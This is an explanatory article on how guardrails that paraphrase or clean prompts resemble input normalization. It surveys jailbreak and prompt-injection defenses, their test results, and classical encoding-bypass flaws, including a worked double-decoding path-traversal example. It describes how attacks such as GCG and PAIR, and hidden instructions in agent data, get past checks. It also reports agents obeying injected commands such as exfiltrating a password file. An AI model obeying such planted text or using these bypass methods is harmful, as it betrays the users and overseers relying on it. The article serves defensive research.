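# Lessons from input-normalization bypasses for guardrails that rewrite prompts

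## What is input normalization, and how does rewriting a prompt resemble it?

Input normalization is the conversion of different forms of the same input into one standard, or canonical, form. Programs need it because they compare text character by character, so they treat two spellings of the same thing as different. Usually this causes only minor problems, such as a search missing a file. But it can also defeat a filter, a component that inspects input and allows or blocks it, because anyone who knows a second spelling of a forbidden word can send that one instead. Software that filters input therefore tends to clean or decode it first, and attackers have long exploited mistakes in how it does so. Some safety components around large language models now do something similar when they paraphrase, translate, strip or restructure a prompt before the model reads it. How well the old mistakes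 predict new ones depends on how closely this rewriting resembles normalization.

### One file, many names

A URL can contain only a limited set of characters, and any others must be encoded. *URI Generic Syntax* (Berners-Lee, 2005), the internet standard for these addresses, defines the method, percent-encoding, which represents each byte as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits. A space becomes %20, so a file named "Laguna Beach" appears in a URL as "Laguna%20Beach". Programs can also encode characters that don't need it. Older software often wrote the tilde as %7E, and ordinary letters have codes too. In the file name "notes", each of the five letters can appear plainly or as a code, and the codes for "n" and "o" each contain a hexadecimal letter that can be upper or lower case. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 strings that name the same file, and a filter that looks for the plain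 word catches only one of them.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character of the world's writing systems, adds more ways to write the same text. The ç in "façade.txt" can be a single character, or a plain c followed by a separate cedilla displayed beneath it. W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026), a draft from the body that sets web standards, illustrates this equivalence with the capital Ç. Both sequences represent the same abstract character, and software should treat them as identical.

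Unicode normalization does not merge look-alike letters from different scripts. For example, the Latin word "scope" can be imitated with five Cyrillic letters that look the same, and normalization rightly keeps the two strings distinct because their letters are different characters. To catch such pairs, the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, publishes a table that maps each character to a representative of the characters it resembles. Running a string through the table produces its "skeleton", and two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. Software uses the skeleton only for this comparison and otherwise keeps using the original string.

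### What a sound normalizer does

Write N(x) for what a normalizer N produces from an input x. A sound one has three properties.

Normalization gives equivalent inputs the same output, so N(x) = N(y) whenever x and y are two forms of one thing. All 72 spellings of "notes" become "notes", and both versions of "façade.txt" become one. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) guarantees that equivalent Unicode strings have a single binary representation once normalized. But someone must first define what counts as equivalent. Ideally, two URLs would be equivalent when they lead to the same resource, but Berners-Lee observes that a program cannot compare resources it does not fully know or control, so the standard defines equivalence by rules about strings. To avoid ever treating addresses of different resources as equivalent, those rules miss some pairs that do lead to the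 same resource, such as two domain names from which one owner serves the same file.

The second property is that normalization preserves meaning, so N(x) still names the file that x named. Careless decoding breaks this property. In a URL, a slash separates folders, while %2F stands for a slash that is part of a name, so decoding "budget%2F2026" turns the name of one file into a path to a file "2026" inside a folder "budget". The URL standard therefore exempts such reserved characters from normalization. Unicode's two stronger forms, NFKC and NFKD, can also change meaning because they erase formatting differences such as superscripts. W3C notes that both turn "8½" into "81/2", which reads as a different number. Deleting invisible characters can change meaning too. For example, the Persian words for "alone" and "bodies" differ only by one zero-width character.

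Finally, normalization is idempotent, meaning that normalizing a second time changes nothing, so N(N(x)) = N(x). The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* page lists this property among the key features of Unicode's normalization forms, but records that between versions 3.0 and 4.0.1 a few exceptional strings needed two passes to reach a stable form. Plain percent-decoding is not idempotent. For example, a file named "sale%20.txt" appears in a URL as "sale%2520.txt", because the percent sign in its name must be encoded as %25. Decoding once recovers the right name, but decoding again yields "sale .txt", which is a different file, so the URL standard forbids the second decoding.

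Idempotence matters because input often passes through several programs, any of which may clean it again. A chain of idempotent steps is not always idempotent itself. According to W3C, software that combines the stronger Unicode forms with case folding, which removes the distinction between capital and small letters, has to run both steps twice because each can produce text that the other would change.

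### Guardrails, and how researchers score attacks on them

A guardrail is a component outside a language model that checks or changes its inputs or outputs for safety. The model it protects is the target model. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what it would normally refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model processes for someone else, such as a web page, so the user is often the victim.

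Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and test of jailbreak guardrails, write down what it takes to beat a guardrail that inspects prompts. For a prompt P, a response R and a harmful goal G, the attack succeeds when

Assess(P) = allow and Judge(R, G) = true,

that is, when the guardrail lets the prompt through and the response still achieves the goal. In this formula the guardrail assesses the same P that the model answers. A rewriting guardrail, one that changes the prompt's text or structure before the target model reads it, breaks that identity. The model now answers N(P), and it becomes a real question whether the check covered P, N(P) or both.

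The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks, or of target behaviors, on which the attacker succeeds. It depends on the attack and the judge as much as on the defense. Against Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no guardrail, a set of ready-made harmful prompts in Bengali succeeded 4.4% of the time, while X-Teaming, a system of attack agents that cooperate over several turns of conversation, succeeded 91% of the time. Wang and colleagues counted a success only when GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gave the response the top mark for harm.

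The Bengali prompts are a fixed test, meaning that the attack prompts were written in advance, without regard to the defense. X-Teaming is an adaptive attack, meaning that the attacker revises it in response to the defense or retries it. Adaptivity does not explain the whole gap between 4.4% and 91%, since TAP, another adaptive method, reached only 13% on the same model.

The opposite error is a false refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request. Guardrails make a similar error when they block such a request themselves. In the same tests, one guardrail blocked 22.1% of a sample of harmless requests that sound toxic.

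### The path of a prompt

A prompt contains a user's message and sometimes a document, such as an email, that an application fetches and adds to the message. The rewriter changes this text. A classifier, often another language model, then scores the result and either blocks it or passes it to the target model. The model's answer may also be checked before it is returned.

The system in *SRD-GUARD* (2026) varies this arrangement. It first writes several variants of a request that remove some of any surrounding scenario or role assignment, then has several model-based evaluators score the original and the variants together. It blocks a request that reaches a danger threshold. If a variant scores as riskier than the original, the system sends the riskiest version to the target model with a safety warning, so the model may answer text the user never wrote.

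*Reflex-Guard* (2026) puts a decoder before its classifier because the classifier cannot easily tell encoded prompts from harmless text. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) translates prompts into English before its detectors run, a step it calls "multilingual input normalization". Both designs convert the text to help the detector, much as a skeleton is made for comparison. A rewriting guardrail in the full sense also passes the converted text to the target model.

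Rewriting ranges from mechanical to interpretive. Character clean-up replaces look-alike characters and deletes invisible ones. Decoding turns encoded passages into plain text. Perturbation changes characters at random to try to break attacks that depend on an exact string. Translation puts the prompt into another language. Paraphrasing uses a language model to reword the request. Restructuring takes the prompt apart, for instance to remove a role-play frame and keep the request inside it.

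Character clean-up is close to normalization in the classical sense. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-written text rather than a guardrail, describes a pipeline that replaces look-alike characters, applies Unicode normalization and removes every invisible formatting character. The pipeline is deterministic and idempotent, but it doesn't always preserve meaning. For example, removing invisible characters would make the Persian words for "alone" and "bodies" identical.

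### Where the comparison is weakest

Paraphrasing resembles input normalization less closely, because English has no specification that fixes its meaning. URLs do, so when two programs interpret a URL differently, someone can check which one is wrong. A paraphraser might reasonably change "the file called Notes on Rome" to "the file about Roman history". For many purposes the two requests are the same, but not for finding the file. The rewriting step in *SRD-GUARD* is meant to keep whatever is essential to a request's meaning, but no rule defines what is essential, so that is a matter of judgment.

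Paraphrasing may not have any of these three properties. Two wordings of the same request generally won't be rewritten as the same text, because there is no agreed canonical form. A language model that samples its words at random may even return different outputs for the same input.

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence on idempotence. Eight models paraphrased English sentences and then their own output, for 15 rounds in all. The texts tended to alternate between two forms and did not settle on one, so each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds before. A sentence about the filibuster, for example, went from "a safeguard to prevent" to "a protection to stop" and back.

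The researchers measured the effect with a score,

τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) · Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), summed from i = 3 to M,

where Tᵢ is the text after round i, M is the number of rounds and d is the edit distance between two texts, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60 on the English sentences and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. A text that had stopped changing altogether would score 1, so a high τ does not by itself prove alternation. The better evidence is the round-by-round comparison, in which the odd rounds form one cluster and the even rounds another. Picking a different paraphrasing prompt at random each round did not break the pattern, and neither did switching between models.

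This suggests that a guardrail rewriting a prompt a second time will often produce new text even when the meaning stays the same. Paraphrase is therefore not a normalizer in the strict sense. The study used ordinary prose rather than attacks, and a guardrail may well rewrite only once, so the results don't show how often a rewritten prompt is dangerous.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the attacks that got past layered defenses in a 2024 competition and concludes that normalization counters disguises of form but not those that work on meaning. People paraphrase and restructure prompts to try to counter disguises of meaning, even though no canonical form exists for them.

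Some classical failures do not depend on a canonical form. They can occur wherever a chain of components handles the same input in turn, and a rewriting guardrail is part of such a chain. Three lessons from these failures are worth testing against the evidence. First, a program should decode its input before checking it, which is the rule behind *CWE-180* in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. Second, a filter and the program it protects may interpret the same input differently, which is called an interpretation mismatch. In an example from W3C, a plain text editor fails to find the word "suçon" in a file that spells the ç as a code, while a browser finds it. Third, an input can change between being checked and being used. Programmers call this check-to-use gap time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. For example, Berners-Lee warns that a URL that returned one page during the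 check may return a different one later.

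## How do rewriting guardrails work, and what do they stop in fixed tests?

Much of the early work on rewriting guardrails aimed to stop a single attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a string of apparent gibberish to the end of a harmful request. A program searches for this suffix by swapping tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads. It uses the model's gradients to pick promising swaps and keeps those that make a compliant answer more likely. The search takes hundreds of thousands of queries. The resulting suffix seems to depend on its exact tokens, so a defender could hope that almost any change to the prompt would stop it from working.

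The tests from 2023 and 2024 used models such as Vicuna and Llama 2, which are now several generations old, so the attack success rates are out of date. The tests are still useful for comparing the defenses with one another and across kinds of attack.

### Paraphrasing and retokenization

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two ways of changing prompts in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. In the first, a second model, GPT-3.5-turbo, is given a one-line instruction to paraphrase the whole prompt, and the target model receives only the paraphrase. The paraphrase should preserve a request in plain English but not reproduce a string of gibberish closely enough for the attack to work.

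On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, paraphrasing cut GCG's attack success rate from 79% to 5%. Harmful requests with no suffix also succeeded 5% of the time, so paraphrasing removed the suffix's entire effect. On Guanaco-7B, the rate fell from 96% to 33%, compared with 31% with no suffix. On Alpaca-7B, GCG still succeeded 88% of the time after paraphrasing, because removing a suffix only returns a model to its usual behavior, and Alpaca answered 95% of harmful requests without any attack.

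The few points that Alpaca did lose came from the paraphraser, which sometimes refused to reword a harmful prompt. An attack may therefore have to get past the safety training of two models. But GPT-3.5-turbo, the paraphraser, also occasionally answered a harmless prompt instead of rewording it, and the target model then received the answer as though the user had written it. Vicuna replied by thanking the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspected that this explained part of the roughly 10% loss in answer quality on a general benchmark.

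The milder defense leaves the text unchanged but alters how the tokenizer splits it into tokens. Tokenizers build long tokens by merging short ones. Jain and colleagues skipped a random share of these merges, so a word such as "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". With 40% of merges skipped, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon-7B-Instruct. Paraphrasing worked much better on Vicuna and Guanaco. Models may also refuse plain harmful requests less reliably when the tokens are unfamiliar.

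### Many altered copies and a vote

A single random change may miss the part of the prompt that matters, so *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) alters several copies of the prompt and compares the answers.

SmoothLLM makes N copies and changes q percent of the characters in each. It can insert random characters, swap existing ones for random ones, or overwrite one continuous stretch. The target model answers every copy, and a judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless. The vote comes out as harmful when

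(1/N) · Σ J(Qⱼ) > γ, summed over the N copies Qⱼ,

where J is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is normally one half. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers that agree with the vote. Nothing in this procedure blocks a prompt. If most copies produce harmful answers, the user gets a harmful answer.

Voting therefore helps only when most of the altered copies defeat the attack. Let α be the probability that one copy does. The vote comes out harmless with probability

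Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

which is the chance that at least half of the copies produce harmless answers. If α is 0.8, ten copies raise the chance of a harmless outcome to 99.4%. If α is 0.3, ten copies lower it to 15%, because the vote now favors the attack.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues made what they called a simplifying assumption, that each suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and succeeds otherwise. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), a follow-up on a probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM, points out that this requires the jailbreak to fail for every suffix that differs in k or more places. A single variant that still works breaks the assumption, so the reliability of the guarantee depends on how closely real suffixes follow this cut-off. GCG suffixes followed it fairly closely.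 Changing a tenth of the characters in a suffix could bring the success rate below 1%.

The full defense did about as well. Without it, GCG succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna-13B and 51% of the time against Llama 2 7B. With character swaps and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. Even two copies, which require one more query than an undefended model, cut the rates to 13.9% and 3.1% when a tenth of the characters were changed.

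Some of the published results use the best values of N and q from a sweep, which favors the defense. The judge for GCG makes the defense look weaker, because it counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a jailbreak. That includes complaints that the question makes no sense, which heavily altered prompts often drew.

Robey and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM against PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes a persuasive prompt in plain English and revises it until the target model complies. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. Based on the formula, voting may be less effective against PAIR because a few wrong letters rarely disable a persuasive prompt, so more of the altered copies still carry the attack.

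### Rewriting with the meaning intact

Random characters also damage harmless prompts, sometimes so badly that the model can no longer follow them. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) kept the vote but replaced the random changes with seven kinds of rewriting that are supposed to preserve meaning. A language model corrects the prompt's spelling, puts its verbs in the past tense, substitutes synonyms, translates it into French, summarizes it, paraphrases it, or reformats it with headings and lists.

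The simplest version rewrites every copy of the prompt in the same way. The most elaborate version uses a small network to choose rewrites for each prompt. The network was trained on GCG and PAIR attacks and on harmless instructions, and rewarded whenever the target model refused an attack or handled a harmless instruction correctly. After training, it tended to choose summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling correction and tense changes, which alter little, for harmless prompts.

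Ji and colleagues generated attacks against undefended models and replayed them against the same models with each defense in place, so this is a fixed test. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used AutoDAN, which starts from handwritten jailbreaks and evolves them with a genetic algorithm while keeping them readable. The table gives attack success rates in percent. Each attack used 50 harmful requests, so one request changes a rate by two percentage points and small differences between rows mean little.

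| Defense | Vicuna-13B, GCG | Vicuna-13B, PAIR | Vicuna-13B, AutoDAN | Llama 2 7B, GCG | Llama 2 7B, PAIR | Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 86 | 76 |
| One paraphrase by a second model | 20 | 36 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 16 |
| SmoothLLM with swaps | 0 | 46 | 56 | 0 | 36 | 10 |
| Spelling correction and vote | 14 | 52 | 50 | 0 | 60 | 28 |
| Summary and vote | 4 | 28 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
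| Learned choice and vote | 2 | 20 | 26 | 0 | 24 | 0 |

### Why gibberish is easier to rewrite than prose

Every defense in the table did better against GCG than against PAIR on both models. A GCG suffix depends on its exact wording, which a paraphrase changes. A PAIR prompt uses a story or a pretext to make the request seem acceptable, and a faithful paraphrase keeps that story because it is part of the prompt's meaning. Preserving meaning is one of the three properties of a sound normalizer, but here it helps the attacker.

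The contrast between attacks is clearest with spelling correction, which on Llama 2 stopped every GCG attack but left PAIR's success rate at 60%. It changes much of a GCG suffix, but PAIR prompts rarely contain spelling mistakes. Summarizing worked better on prose attacks because a summary can drop the fictional setting and keep the request. But it can also drop details from harmless prompts, and with this defense Vicuna's score on a test of following detailed instructions fell from 46.8% to 29.1%. With the learned choice of treatments, the score fell only to 44.2%.

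AutoDAN shows that whether a prompt survives paraphrasing depends on how it works, not on whether a person or a machine wrote it. AutoDAN's prompts are machine-optimized, like GCG's, but read as ordinary prose. They survived paraphrasing more often than PAIR's on Vicuna but less often on Llama 2, so the target model also matters.

A paraphraser doesn't always discard the gibberish either. When Ji and colleagues sorted Vicuna's paraphrases of 100 GCG prompts, the suffix had vanished in 17 and become a readable instruction in the other 83, for example about the tone or format of the answer. They then showed people a model's answer and two such paraphrases, only one of which came from the prompt behind the answer. People picked the right one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gibberish thus seems to have a meaning for the model, which paraphrasing puts into plain words. The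 attack still usually fails, presumably because the target model detects a harmful request more easily when the whole prompt is in ordinary language.

### Working back from the answer

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that replaces the attacker's wording with a request inferred from the model's answer. The target model first answers the original prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, a second model reads only the answer and guesses what request could have led to it. The target model then responds to this reconstructed request. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal, and if it complies, the user gets the original answer.

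The reasoning is that a harmful answer reveals what the user wanted, even if the prompt hid it. A poorly reconstructed request could lead the system to refuse a harmless prompt, so the system also measures how probable the original answer is given the reconstruction. If the probability is too low, it ignores the reconstruction and returns the original answer.

Backtranslation is not strictly a rewriting guardrail, because the target model processes the original prompt before anything rewrites it. The rewritten version is used only as a test, much like the Unicode skeleton.

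The fixed tests again used 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. On Vicuna-13B, AutoDAN succeeded 96% of the time with no defense, 76% with SmoothLLM, 70% with paraphrasing and 4% with backtranslation. On GPT-3.5-turbo, PAP, an attack that uses persuasion techniques, succeeded 92% of the time with no defense, 80% with SmoothLLM, 62% with paraphrasing and 30% with backtranslation. These gaps fit the explanation about prose, since backtranslation does not preserve the persuasive wording.

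On Vicuna, however, paraphrasing left PAIR with a 20% success rate and GCG with 16%, a difference of only two requests out of 50. Paraphrasing therefore tends to work better against gibberish, but the size of the advantage varies with the attack and the model.

### A rewriter that keeps learning

PAIR and AutoDAN improve a prompt over many attempts, while the defenses so far handle each attempt without using earlier ones. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a small language model that rewrites each prompt before it reaches the target model and continues to train while in use. Its training has three stages.

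First, the rewriter learns to turn a jailbreak prompt back into the plain harmful request behind it. Next, it learns from the target model's answers, earning a reward when the answer to a harmless prompt resembles a human-written reference answer or the answer to a jailbreak resembles a refusal. Finally, during use, the system treats every prompt that the target model refuses as harmful and updates the rewriter so that similar prompts draw refusals too. It also keeps training the rewriter on old harmless and jailbreak examples so that the rewriter does not forget how to handle harmless prompts.

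An attacker who sends one small variation after another could push these updates too far in a single direction. The system therefore splits each new gradient g, which says how to change the rewriter, into a part parallel to the running average of past gradients and a part at right angles to it. It then shrinks the parallel part:

g′ = λ · g∥ + g⊥, with λ = 0.01.

Removing this step raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 by 10.9 points, more than removing any other component did.

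Kaneko and colleagues tested the rewriter against five attacks that improve over repeated attempts, on GPT-4o-mini, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3 70B. For each test, they excluded that attack from the rewriter's earlier training. On Llama 3, the PAIR attack succeeded 98% of the time with no defense, 90% with paraphrasing and 73% with SmoothLLM. The new rewriter reduced this to 61% without learning during use and 31% with it. On GPT-4o-mini, the rates, in the same order, were 69%, 66%, 60%, 43% and 30%. These figures come from the Llama Guard classifier. The study's two other measures gave mostly lower rates but also showed a clear drop.

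The attacks ran against the defended models and could adapt to them, so these were not fixed tests. This is probably one reason paraphrasing looks so much weaker here than in the earlier work, although the models and judges also differ. The rewriter is also less like normalization than paraphrasing is. Its parameters change during use, so it could rewrite the same prompt differently from one day to the next, even if it always chose its most probable wording.

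### Cleaning what an agent reads

A guardrail against prompt injection can usually trust the user's request, whereas a guardrail against jailbreaks can't. This helps when protecting an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. The guardrail can compare what the agent reads with the user's request and remove anything meant to replace the request.

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, gave this job to an off-the-shelf language model. The model decides whether a piece of retrieved data contains an injected instruction and, if it does, copies out the offending text. The system then deletes that text and passes the rest of the data to the agent. The copy often differs from the original in spaces or punctuation, so an exact search could fail. PromptArmor therefore searches for the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them. Normalization addresses a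 larger version of this problem.

The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, office work and a messaging service, with 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. GPT-4.1 acted as the agent. An attack counted as successful if any of four standard wordings achieved the attacker's goal. Without a defense, attacks succeeded 54.5% of the time. With GPT-4.1 as the cleaner, none succeeded. The success rate was 0.47% with GPT-4o, 0.08% with o4-mini and 6.8% with the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, which also wrongly flagged 11.2% of clean data.

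A model that is easy to fool as an agent can thus still be good at detecting the same attacks when that is its only task. GPT-4.1 missed 0.13% of the contaminated data and wrongly flagged 0.56% of the clean data. Deletion also had an advantage over blocking, because the agent could continue working with what remained. It completed the user's task without carrying out the attacker's in 72% of attacked runs, up from 64% without a defense. These results cover only four widely known attack wordings, so they provide little evidence about attackers who write new ones.

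*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) presents a model trained to remove injected instructions from data. Its developers decided against deleting every imperative sentence because harmless data contains those too, such as "Preheat the oven" in a recipe the user wants help with. DataFilter instead reads the user's request along with the data and removes only the instructions unrelated to the task. It learned this from examples of clean and contaminated data, each paired with the correct output. DataFilter's model writes out the cleaned data itself, whereas PromptArmor identifies a passage for ordinary software to cut out.

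### Marking text without rewording it

Other designs keep the retrieved content but mark it as untrusted. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes spotlighting, in which a system inserts marks into the untrusted text or encodes it so that the model can tell where it is. A simpler method puts fixed labels, called delimiters, at the beginning and end of the text. Both methods count as rewriting guardrails because they change the prompt's structure, but neither removes an attack. They depend on the target model to treat the marked passage as data.

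The evidence on delimiters is mixed. In the AgentDojo tests by Shi and colleagues, delimiters lowered attack success only from 54.5% to 51.5%, while repeating the user's request lowered it to 29.9%. INFUSE found a much larger effect for delimiters.

### Five defenses in INFUSE

INFUSE is a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line. An agent gets a legitimate job, such as fixing a bug, and runs commands in an isolated environment. In the files or program output, it encounters a hidden instruction to do something else, such as uploading a password file. Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models using 40 jobs and 56 handwritten attacks, for a total of 41,824 attack runs. With no defense, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average.

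To compare defenses, the researchers used a subset of 20 attacks and up to 10 jobs, chosen because undefended agents did badly on them. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-4B. Without defenses, attack success averaged 58.2% on this subset, so the reductions below would not carry over to the benchmark as a whole.

Explicit instructions worked best, cutting average attack success by 43.9 points, to 14.3%. This defense put the user's request in brackets, told the agent to follow only the text inside them, and repeated that rule after everything the agent read. Delimiters cut average attack success by 32.5 points. This version of delimiters also added a sentence to each marked passage telling the agent not to follow instructions in untrusted data. That sentence may account for part of the reduction, which could help explain the contrast with AgentDojo.

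Paraphrasing reduced attack success by only 16.3 points. Before the agent read a text, its own model rewrote it as neutral, factual information, with instructions to remove commands but leave code, file paths and numbers unchanged. Two general-purpose safety classifiers, which replaced suspicious text with a notice, had similar attack success rates of 43.8% and 44.0%.

Attack success was higher with paraphrasing than without it on two of the five models, by 2.5 points on GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points on Qwen2.5-14B. Both rises could be noise. The design gives about 140 paraphrased runs and 200 undefended runs for each of these models. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.5 points, larger than either rise.

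Another reason for doubt is that the undefended runs for these two models covered ten jobs, while the paraphrased runs covered only seven. Across the whole benchmark, undefended attacks succeeded about 22% of the time on the three missing jobs and 43% on the other seven, so dropping the three raises the average from roughly 37% to 43% even without a defense. The gap may differ for these models and these 20 attacks, but a shift of that size would more than account for both rises and would mean that paraphrasing helped somewhat more than the reported figures suggest.

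Four of the five models ran on only seven jobs with each of three defenses: paraphrasing, explicit instructions and delimiters. Because all three share this gap in coverage, it does little to explain why paraphrasing came last among them. The comparison with the two classifiers is less reliable because their runs don't have this gap.

It is harder to say why paraphrasing did so much worse here than deletion did in PromptArmor, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't test PromptArmor and the benchmarks differ. One notable design difference is that the INFUSE paraphraser received only the text it had to rewrite, while PromptArmor and DataFilter also receive the user's request, which helps them distinguish instructions that belong to the task from those that don't.

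The defenses also changed how often agents finished the user's job, with effects that varied widely by model. Explicit instructions raised the completion rate by 42.4 points on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 8.6 points on GPT-4o-mini but lowered it by 16.9 points on Gemma-3-12B. Delimiters lowered it by 18.3 points on Gemma-3-12B and 3.6 points on GPT-4o-mini. Without defenses, agents completed 63.2% of jobs across the full benchmark when nobody attacked them and 51.3% under attack.

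An attack can succeed even when the model finishes its job. GPT-5 completed 94.3% of its jobs under attack, yet the attacks succeeded in 26.3% of its runs. It often treated the hidden instruction as a required step of the job, so it followed the instruction and finished the job too.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried three defenses that don't rewrite anything. Two of them restrict which commands an agent may run, and neither clearly reduced attack success. One, Progent, was associated with a rise in attack success from 6.5% to 27.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it lowered completion by roughly two thirds or more on three of the four models with completion data. The researchers had adapted both controls to the command line, so these results may not hold for the original systems. The third defense, Meta-SecAlign, trains the model itself to resist attacks. It reduced attack success from 25.8% to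 11.5% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a 70-billion-parameter one.

The absolute rates in INFUSE are less certain than the larger differences between defenses, because GPT-4o-mini judged all the runs and, in a sample that people also labeled, missed 24 of the 60 cases in which the agent had followed the hidden instruction. The surrounding software also matters. Of the attacks that had worked in the researchers' own setup, only 22.4% worked again when replayed against the same models in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI.

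## Must the check come after every decoding and cleaning step?

Designers of a guardrail that both rewrites prompts and checks them for danger must decide which step comes first. Web server programmers face the same choice with addresses and have been getting it wrong for more than twenty-five years.

### Two flaws in one web server

A web server should give visitors only the files in its web folders. But two dots in a path stand for the parent folder, so a visitor might use them to reach the rest of the disk. Microsoft's web server, Internet Information Server (IIS), was supposed to refuse such paths. CERT/CC's *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal via extended unicode* (2000), a notice from a security center at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how attackers could get past this check by writing the same path with certain Unicode characters. They could then read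 files and run programs on the server. Microsoft (2000) blamed a "canonicalization error", and its patch made IIS treat the malformed addresses as invalid.

File permissions limited the damage because the operating system applies them to the file itself, however a visitor spells the address. Attackers got only the rights of the account that IIS uses for anonymous visitors, but on a default installation those rights covered most operating system commands.

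A second flaw followed about half a year later. According to CERT/CC's *IIS decodes filenames superfluously after applying security checks* (2001), IIS decoded a file name, checked the result, and then decoded it again. If an attacker encoded a dangerous path twice, it was still encoded when the check ran, and the second decoding turned it into a reference to a file outside the web folders. IIS had followed the usual advice to decode before checking, but the unnecessary second decoding produced a path that it never checked.

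### The rule, worked through on a file path

T₁ is everything a system does to an input x before the check, and T₂ is everything it does afterward. The check runs on T₁(x), but the program uses T₂(T₁(x)). If A is the set of strings that the check allows, passing the check proves only that T₁(x) is in A. The program is certain to use an allowed string only if T₂ never turns a string in A into one outside it.

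Suppose a restaurant's web server gives visitors its menus but blocks any path that contains the folder name "drafts". In percent-encoding, %25 stands for the percent sign and %64 for the letter d. A visitor asks for "%2564rafts/menu.txt", and the server decodes twice, as IIS did:

1. The first decoding turns %25 into a percent sign, which gives "%64rafts/menu.txt".
2. The check looks for "drafts", doesn't find it, and allows the request.
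3. The second decoding turns %64 into d, and the server opens "drafts/menu.txt".

The restaurant could remove the second decoding. The server would then look for a folder literally named "%64rafts" and find nothing. It could move the check to the end. Or it could keep the current order and refuse any name that another decoding would change, but this would also block some legitimate files, such as one whose real name is "sale%20.txt".

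MITRE's catalogue divides such mistakes by what happens after the check. CWE-179 covers the general case, in which a program checks input before a protective step that modifies it. CWE-180 applies when that later step is normalization, and CWE-174 when the program decodes the same input twice. For all three, MITRE advises programmers to convert input to the form the application uses internally, then check it, and not decode it again afterward.

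CMU SEI's *IDS01-J. Normalize strings before validating them*, a Java coding rule, illustrates the error with a filter that looks for angle brackets, which web pages use to mark scripts. Unicode's stronger normalization forms convert some other characters into angle brackets. If the program normalizes only after the check, the filter misses those brackets. Normalizing before the check fixes the error.

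### Defenses that brought the flaw with them

MITRE notes that errors of this kind usually come from badly built defenses and so may become more common as more programmers try to write secure code. Two later cases fit that expectation.

*CVE-2021-41773* (2021), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, traces a serious flaw in Apache HTTP Server to a 2021 change in how the software normalizes paths. Version 2.4.49, but no earlier version, let attackers reach files outside the folders that an administrator had opened to visitors and, in some configurations, run programs. The developers corrected the code two days after the flaw was reported on September 29, according to MITRE's record.

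Their fix was incomplete. Debian's *CVE-2021-42013* lists a second flaw of the same kind that remained in version 2.4.50. *Vulnerabilities in Apache HTTP Server* (2021), an advisory from CERT-EU, the security team of the EU's institutions, dates the two fixes to October 4 and 8 and says attackers were already exploiting the first flaw. Servers that kept Apache's usual default rule, which denies access to everything an administrator has not opened, still refused these requests. Like file permissions on IIS, that rule was a separate barrier. A check placed after the normalizer helps little if the normalizer fails to recognize some dangerous paths.

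Auth.js, a library that websites use to sign people in, had an ordering error as recently as July 2026. One of its sign-in methods emails the user a link in place of a password. GitLab's *GHSA-7rqj-j65f-68wh* (2026) explains that Auth.js checked the address for a single @ sign before any Unicode normalization took place. An attacker could include a different character that normalization converts into @. The address passed the check, and the website's mail software then normalized it into one with two @ signs. The mail software might then send the link to the attacker, who could sign in as the victim. OSV's *CVE-2026-73420* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.1 out of 10.

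In this case, Auth.js checked the address, and a mail library from other developers then applied T₂. Websites were at risk only if they combined the built-in check with mail software that normalizes addresses. Auth.js fixed this by applying the same normalization before its check, which can then detect the extra @ sign.

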